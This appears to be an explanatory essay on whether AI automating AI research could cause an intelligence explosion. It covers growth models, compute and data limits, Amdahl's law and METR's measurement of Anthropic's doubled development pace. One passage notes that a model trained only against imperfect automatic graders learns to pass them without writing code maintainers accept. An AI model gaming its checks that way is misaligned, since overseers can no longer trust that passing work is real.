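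However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful to researchers. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the gain per point would have risen from 6 to 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the figure has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is uncertain too. One of the listed estimates is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all stages of development are included. Changing only that number would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent a point, which the loop would already pass. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit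 of effort is achieving less than the calculation assumes, which raises the threshold.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, thinks the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, although he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models two kinds of improvement separately: AI becomes able to do more of the research tasks, and it does the tasks it has already taken over at lower cost. An explosion requires both to happen quickly, because neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli finds that AI probably takes on new tasks fast enough, and that the fall in cost is right on the borderline. When the model's inputs were drawn at random from their plausible ranges, 49 per cent of the simulations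 produced a self-sustaining acceleration.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think an intelligence explosion is unlikely. According to the economics blogger Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they accept that AI progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

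That conclusion is evidence that β is above zero, which most people on the other side accept. An explosion depends on whether β is smaller than λ, and ideas can get steadily harder to find while r stays far above 1, as the history of computer chips illustrates. A rising price per unit of progress is also hard to interpret, because it depends on the unit. On the Epoch index, each additional point takes about 17 per cent more computing power than the last if algorithms stay the same, so the price per point would rise even if research were no less productive. Garicano and Imas's finding counts against an explosion to the extent that the difficulty of finding ideas is rising quickly.

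### Accelerations that stall

Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and think it likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

Suppose training involves two processes that each account for half of the computing bill, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total bill by 45 per cent, but making it ten times cheaper again cuts the remaining bill by only 8 per cent. Progress can speed up while the improvable process is still a large share of the bill, because savings there free up resources for more research. Once the other process accounts for nearly all of the bill, the acceleration ends unless AI learns to improve that process too.

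A spurt can also end because a method has little room left to improve. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip use 50 per cent of its capacity, research can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where results are easy to check, as when researchers are trying to make a program run faster. Designing a new kind of network is harder to speed up, since researchers may need an expensive training run to find out whether it works.

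METR found some direct evidence for this pattern when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars, while extra spending on people kept producing gains for longer. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so they show that returns can collapse quickly, but not that they usually do. The recent speed-up that METR found at Anthropic could be the start of a long acceleration or a short burst that levels off in the same way.

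### The time each round takes

The growth model treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a system before it can contribute. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this delay makes a large difference to the mathematics. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. (He also uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β.)

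If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round makes a finite improvement, so capability cannot reach infinity by any date, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. Capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time, for example if each round takes nine tenths as long as the one before. Even a fixed gain per round, without compounding, would then make capability infinite.

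Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting its own instructions and tools, but he expects these loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

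He finds it quite plausible that AI capabilities will first grow exponentially at a pace set by human researchers. In this scenario, as AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, which eventually levels off as the systems approach some limit. For example, if the minimum were three months and each round doubled efficiency, software efficiency would increase sixteenfold every year, compared with threefold on the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use for the recent past.

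The argument therefore rules out infinite growth but offers little reassurance about fast takeoff. Ord himself points out that a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the curve kept its shape. He also notes that the economists' model covers the efficiency of AI labour but not gains in intelligence. Since AI researchers could pursue both, he sees the model as something of a lower bound.

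### What would settle r

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the computing power used for each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithms are improving, and to say how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. There are no public figures for spending on AI systems used as researchers. Total spending would also help, but only with a price index, because computing gets cheaper every year while researchers do not. Tadepalli's results suggest starting with efficiency, because uncertainty about how fast it improves accounts for 45 per cent of his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures in a standard form.

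Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now add more than further analysis of the existing data. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues concede that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of people. The company could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be cheaper still. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer how far labour and computing power can replace each other from data on four AI companies, but the results were inconclusive.

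Such a trial would mainly measure λ, since it compares larger and smaller teams working on the same problems at the same time. To estimate β, researchers have to follow a field long enough to see how much harder its problems become as software improves. The two measurements together would give r and also the difference between λ and β, which can't be calculated from the historical ratio of growth rates.

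Even good measurements would apply only to the range of abilities that AI systems had reached by then. Ord imagines a system whose capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. In the standard model, this pattern means that capability will become infinite at a definite date, but if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would always remain finite. He therefore recommends tracking how r changes over time, and suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

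## Compute and data as limits on automated research

Twenty million automated researchers would have far more ideas than anyone could test. Machine learning researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new method will work, so they test it by training a model, which takes chips. Automating all its research would not immediately give a company more chips, and the automated researchers would use some of those it had. Tadepalli's model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* covers only the chips that run those researchers. It leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and Tadepalli accepts that a shortage of these could slow progress. How much it would do so depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

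### Complements and substitutes

Two inputs are complements if a shortage of one limits output no matter how much there is of the other. For example, a taxi firm with ten cars gains almost nothing from a thousandth driver. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes.

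Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the standard economic formula to AI research. Let N be the number of researchers and K the amount of compute, each as a multiple of today's level. If both have equal weight:

research effort = (½N^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If the company gets no new chips, K stays at 1. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2N/(N + 1). A hundredfold increase in researchers then raises effort by a factor of 1.98, and no number of researchers can more than double it. Similarly, if every advance took six months of thinking and then six months of testing, unlimited thinkers could eliminate only the thinking time. At σ = 2, ρ is ½ and the formula becomes (½√N + ½)², so a hundredfold increase in researchers raises effort about thirtyfold.

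| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Applied to AI research, that figure would cap research effort at about six times today's level. Ideas would also get harder to find. If each doubling of software efficiency halves the pace that a given effort can achieve, a sixfold pace falls back to today's once software is six times as efficient. Starting from the recent rate of threefold a year, the speed-up would last about nine months and produce gains that would otherwise have taken about twenty. This fits Epoch AI's claim that an explosion based on software alone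 would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu worked out what an explosion would require in each case. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies, and r, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight of researchers in the formula must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of humans could have set one off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

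Even the middle case counts against an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the effective return to roughly a third of its original value and leaves it below 1.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research they want to do. If compute gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more of it per researcher, σ is 2.

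They calculated σ with two measures. With raw compute, σ was 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. They then counted frontier experiments, meaning how many training runs the company's research compute could support if each were as large as its biggest. With this measure, σ was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

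The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. Over the decade, companies shifted their research budgets from wages towards compute. Raw compute became much cheaper over that time, so by that measure companies were using it to replace other inputs. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as it became more expensive, probably because they couldn't do without it.

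Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right. The data for raw compute are better. However, if that version were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The other version depends heavily on a guess that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, which is the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

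Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 per cent. The method uses only changes over time, so an error in the ratio would affect both estimates of σ if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years, but not if the factor was constant.

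Whitfill and Wu report that other versions of the analysis gave qualitatively similar results, but the raw-compute estimate fell to 0.89, in the range that indicates complements, when they calculated compute prices differently. Chan and colleagues reasonably call the evidence on compute mixed. The choice between the two versions depends on whether researchers need larger experiments as the largest models grow, which the data cannot show.

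### Improvements that need large training runs

Fixed compute could also limit progress by making good ideas less useful. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network developers used for text before the transformer.

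They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy target score to 29-fold at a harder one. They estimated that the advantage was about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017, and that at 2023 levels an early version of the transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data added a factor of 3.7, and its benefits also depend on scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

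A developer limited to very small training runs would have seen much less progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that such a developer would have gained perhaps twentyfold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's Law would bring in the same time. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations that small errors in the slopes could change substantially. The study also covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is better supported than the exact multiples.

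Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million has no effect unless T also increases. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips might turn to other methods, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

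Forethought, which generally defends the possibility of an explosion, takes this objection seriously in a later article. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r should also be halved. Halving Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1.

### Getting more out of the same chips

The main reply to the compute objection is that researchers need chips only to run experiments, and experiments can use less compute. If researchers can predict the result of a full-sized training run from a run one-thousandth the size, they can do a thousand times as many tests on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that people already extrapolate successfully from very small runs.

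A fixed advantage of this kind raises the limit on research only once. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from runs a thousandth of the size multiplies the number of useful experiments by a thousand but doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To keep accelerating research, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that their experiments kept shrinking relative to the largest models.

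Gundlach and colleagues also point out that an improvement that helps mainly at large scale may look modest, or even harmful, in a small trial, so researchers could discard the best ideas. But they detected the transformer's growing advantage in their own experiments using models tiny by today's standards. They knew which design to look at, but this is still some evidence that a careful series of small runs can show what happens at larger sizes.

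Better judgement would save compute too. With abundant AI labour, a company could think harder about which ideas to test, design each test to answer more questions, and stop unpromising runs early. Forethought points out that economists' estimates of σ come from adding more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. That guess is about human talent, but it suggests that a company can do a lot more with the same chips if it uses them better.

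Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can train twice as many such models. A sceptic will answer that the frontier moves at the same time, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same. Forethought responds that over the past ten years training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer frontier-sized experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good response if the measured progress came from new ideas. The results of Gundlach and colleagues weaken it, because they suggest that part of the progress came from using the same ideas in larger runs.

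Forethought also doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply. These usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automated research would change it by factors of thousands. Given more time, firms reorganise production around whatever they have most of, so long-run estimates of σ are closer to 1. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks. Forethought's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, and it expects compute to matter little in the early stages. That looks optimistic given the table above, where 10,000 times the researchers gives a speed of 15 if σ is 0.83 and 100 if σ is 1.

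Forethought put the chance of a software explosion at only 10 to 40 per cent after accounting for limits on compute. It defined an explosion as effective training compute (chips multiplied by software efficiency) growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. A smaller or slower gain could still be a fast takeoff.

### The supply of real problems

Even if compute is no obstacle, AI could become superhuman at AI research without becoming superhuman at much else. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026), formerly of the research centre GovAI, argues that getting good at solving problems requires access to those problems, and that for most kinds of work this access comes only through slow contact with the real world. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that a data centre cut off from the economy would then quickly learn to cure Alzheimer's disease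 or run a large company.

Reed's argument depends on the difference between descriptions of a task and records of someone doing it. The internet is full of advice on the card game Dominion, and a language model trained on it can write persuasive advice of its own. But learning to predict what people say about the game is poor training for winning it. Reed thinks the same is true of most economically important work. Programmers have left behind billions of lines of code, but there is no comparable record of people negotiating a ceasefire or raising money for a company.

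The usual answer is that future systems will learn from fewer examples, as people do. Reed replies that even an enormous gain in efficiency is useless where there are no relevant examples. He also doubts that the AI could generate its own examples. To practise in a simulation, it needs a way to score its attempts, and it can't build a reliable one for work it doesn't yet understand. Some information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal what they want by choosing between real products, so even a highly intelligent simulator can't supply that information in advance.

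An isolated system would therefore improve mainly at its own tests. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. He still expects superintelligence to arrive, but through years of deployment and data collection across the economy, in plain view of everyone else.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model of self-improvement, between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so AI research can accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere grows at an ordinary pace.

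Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much each algorithmic gain still adds to them. Suppose software efficiency doubles in six months, then in three, then in one and a half. If every doubling adds 10 points to a measure of broad capabilities, they accelerate as sharply as research does. If the doublings add 10, 5 and 2.5 points, broad capabilities rise by a steady 1.7 points or so a month, even though research keeps accelerating.

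Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It would probably cover AI research, mathematics and much of programming, since results in these fields are easy to check. But a system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after release, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

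Forethought's reply to Reed relies on this possibility. Forethought agrees that trained networks transfer poorly, so one trained on chess plays Go badly. But learning algorithms transfer much better. The program AlphaZero, for example, used the same algorithm to master both games. AI researchers could therefore develop a highly efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre, test it on the real tasks available to them, and then deploy it to learn everything else from a few months of ordinary data.

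Chess and Go are weak precedents because both are unusually easy to practise. Forethought's other example, the human brain, evolved among hunters on the savannah and can learn string theory, which shows that one learning algorithm can cover an enormous range. But evolution selected that algorithm through a huge variety of real problems, which Reed says a data centre would lack. An AI company is less isolated than Reed's imagined data centre, since its customers bring it real problems every day. The dispute is partly about whether those problems are varied enough for the company to tell a good general learner from a bad one.

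### Synthetic data for code and for biology

Synthetic data are training examples produced by AI rather than by people. They work best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how this works in mathematics: an AI system generates many problems, attempts them, and keeps only the solutions that pass a check. Developers then train the next model on those solutions. This way, a model can learn from work that is better than its own average attempt.

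Developers need such a method because Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. Forethought admits that going beyond the best human examples will be harder than copying them. It also expects AI to be at a disadvantage with each new technique it invents, since people will not have written millions of pages explaining it. It argues that these handicaps would slow every step by a similar proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if doublings that would have taken 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months each took 50% longer, they would take 9, 7.2 and 5.7 months, and each would still be shorter than the last. The argument fails if the handicap grows, for instance because each new step needs more real-world evidence than the one before.

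Code is the most favourable case for synthetic data. Programs are text, a computer can run them in seconds, and automatic tests can check whether they behave as specified. AI companies also use their own coding tools constantly, so they quickly find out what goes wrong. Reed accepts that code is an exception, but even here the checks are imperfect. He reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. A model trained only against those graders would learn to pass them but might not learn to write code that maintainers would accept.

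AI research involves a lot of coding, but also choosing promising questions and managing large projects. Reed told Transformer that the data for many of these skills do not exist yet, so a shortage could delay the automation of AI research and whatever follows. The head of a company that builds training environments for AI developers said that his work depends on scarce human experts, and that rushing it would "just produce slop". Forethought agrees that a delay at this stage is plausible, but expects the problem to ease once AI does most of the research, because an AI company can then watch its systems fail at real research tasks and create practice material for those failures.

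In biology, feedback is slower, noisier and more expensive, as Chan and colleagues point out. An AI system can propose a million drug molecules in a day, but it cannot check them by itself, because whether they work depends on what happens in cells and patients. A system that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them. Suppose that finding a treatment takes ten two-year trials in sequence. A system that learned five times as much from each trial would finish in four years instead of twenty. But even the most intelligent system would need at least one trial, and therefore two years, unless it found a quicker test to replace the trial. For a drug meant to slow ageing, a single direct test of whether people live longer might take 60 years.

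Self-driving cars had a similar problem. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so a far more efficient learner than today's systems is clearly possible, and Forethought can reasonably expect AI to close much of that gap. But safety limited how fast developers could test cars on public roads, and the work took decades. Both sides of the data dispute expect real-world experiments to delay some of AI's largest effects. They disagree about how much of the economy depends on such experiments, as biology does, and so whether the delay after automated AI research would be months or five to twenty years.

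## How much AI now speeds up AI research

Limits on chips and data matter most once AI does all the research. Today people and AI systems do it together, and the leading companies have begun to measure how much faster this makes them. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI models now help to build their successors but denies that this will lead to a fast takeoff. He argues that a runaway loop requires models to keep producing new models, each with larger gains than the last, without the process losing efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

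### Where automated research loses speed

Lambert's main objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are already good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error rate on text it hasn't seen. But a lower error rate doesn't always make a model more useful to people, and the best researchers have to improve many measures at once and make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, which is especially hard to gain without making the model worse at something else. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searches for better network designs automatically, caused excitement during his doctorate from 2017 to 2022 but never changed his job.

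Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once. Copies of the same model tend to come up with similar solutions, and somebody has to give them work. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40. But very few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day, and Lambert thinks AI managers will soon have the same trouble. According to Smith's summary, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (October 2026) argues that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

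In the growth model, this is a claim about λ, the exponent for how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many agents make progress ten times as fast, but if λ is 0.2, they make it only about two and a half times as fast. Lambert's claim is stronger than a low λ, because he expects gains to stop altogether once progress is limited by the intuition of a few top researchers and the time experiments take. He does not measure where that point lies.

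Finally, Lambert argues that people will go on deciding who gets chips and money. He admits that this will have only a very minor effect on the rate of improvement. He raises it mainly to answer the fear of losing control, since he thinks a company is unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of research computing unsupervised.

### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the problem of parallel agents with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. It gives the general rule behind Thorstad's bottleneck argument, for any process in which some steps get faster and others don't. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

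1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI made 90 days of work in a 100-day research project 100 times faster, that work would take 0.9 days. The other ten days of work would be unchanged, so the whole project would take 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster than before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
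| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast at most of the work, extending it to the remaining tasks helps more than making it faster. An AI that does 99 per cent of the work ten times faster saves as much time as one that does 90 per cent a hundred times faster. Amdahl's law therefore limits the speed-up only as long as the slow tasks stay slow. This limit also depends on the mix of work staying the same, but a company whose engineering has become faster can choose projects that need more engineering and fewer difficult decisions.

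Clark (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI can already speed up a large share of the work. Many research tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a few hours, and by early 2026 the best models could often complete software tasks that would take a person about twelve hours. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he knows the work well but has a stake in the answer. Lambert could accept Clark's description and still reply that the few remaining tasks, choosing what to try and judging the results, are the ones that limit progress.

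### What agents can do without help

If Lambert is right, agents should do well on the pieces of a research project and badly on the whole. Naam reads OpenAI's published results for its agents on real research tasks as evidence that the self-improvement loop is still weak. He takes them to show that performance on those tasks has been roughly flat and that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. In September 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. This is strong evidence that AI cannot yet do research alone, but weaker evidence about how much it speeds research up, because an agent that needs two corrections in an afternoon may still save its user most of the afternoon.

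*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes an independent test that came closer to measuring research itself. The paper starts from the weaknesses of existing tests, most of which either set narrow tasks that are easy to mark or send AI-written papers to anonymous peer reviewers, who are overworked and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents running on frontier models the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

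The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. Lambert predicts this pattern. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors, after months on a question, may judge an answer unlike their own harshly. But they are also the people best able to tell a real answer from a plausible one. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents were also unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

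In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude leads this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Such a large rise in six months is unlikely to be noise, but it could reflect progress on only the easier tasks.

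The index also measures a share of work rather than its speed. If Claude had taken over 26 per cent of the working time and did that part instantly, the whole company would be only 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Any larger speed-up would have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure the speed of the whole company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces METR's summary of the data they obtained. The data included scores for unreleased models, the computing power used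 in training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and records of how much more efficient the company's algorithms had become.

METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

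The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that some of the apparent acceleration is the company catching up with its true level. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also notes METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

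Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that the public cannot use. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, reported a speed-up of 1.7. METR's later figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the codenames of three of these newer models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that, from released models alone, one could argue that the pace changed only once, in a jump with Claude Mythos. Naam's claim in September that there was no sign of an acceleration was a defensible reading of the public record.

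All of these figures concern "well-specified" tasks, meaning ones that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caution that messier work may not have sped up as much. So the doubling shows that Anthropic is getting faster at producing models that do well on such tasks, but not that the models' ability to choose research questions is improving twice as fast.

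### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was before. METR also says other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The most obvious alternative explanation was that Anthropic had started to train much larger models. Some months before METR's report, the writer Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos's leap might be due to an unusually large rise in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. METR had access to the training records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

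This finding does not fully answer the critics Ball mentions, who point to Anthropic's growing total spending on computing power. It covers only the chips used for training, and Anthropic may have gone faster because it devoted many more chips to the agents that assist its staff. AI would still have caused the speed-up in that case, but the speed-up would depend on a growing supply of chips and so would not be self-sustaining. To find out how much of it would remain with a fixed supply, outsiders would need the figures on research computing that Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish. The public version of METR's report does not give these figures in enough detail.

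Anthropic's staff report far larger gains than those measured by benchmarks. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls on the office messaging system, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. That is twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR regards these polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

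METR had reason to be wary of such reports. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's 2025 trial had also shown how wrong such reports can be. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes how 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. With AI, they took 19 per cent longer, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The models in that trial were far weaker than today's, so it is a poor guide to whether AI helps now, but people have not necessarily become better at judging how much time it saves them.

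Even if the twelvefold figure were accurate, the company's overall pace might only have doubled. By Amdahl's law, if 55 per cent of the work becomes twelve times faster and the other 45 per cent, such as waiting for training runs, stays as slow as before, the whole becomes about twice as fast. With the same shares, the earlier sixfold gain would already have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, so doubling everyone's productivity again would have made the company only 9 per cent faster. No gain in staff productivity could raise the pace beyond 2.2 times the old one unless the slow 45 per cent also sped up. The real shares may be quite different, but the calculation shows how employees could truthfully report enormous gains while their company's progress sped up only modestly.

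### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about a hundred pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in it. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

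Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check. He said the redacted details are commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would increase the risks by helping other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

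Anthropic had reasons to want the figure to be either high or low. It was about to go public, and investors may like to hear that progress has doubled. But fast progress also invites regulation, and its chief executive had just called on the industry to slow down. The company's public statements had tended to understate the pace. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

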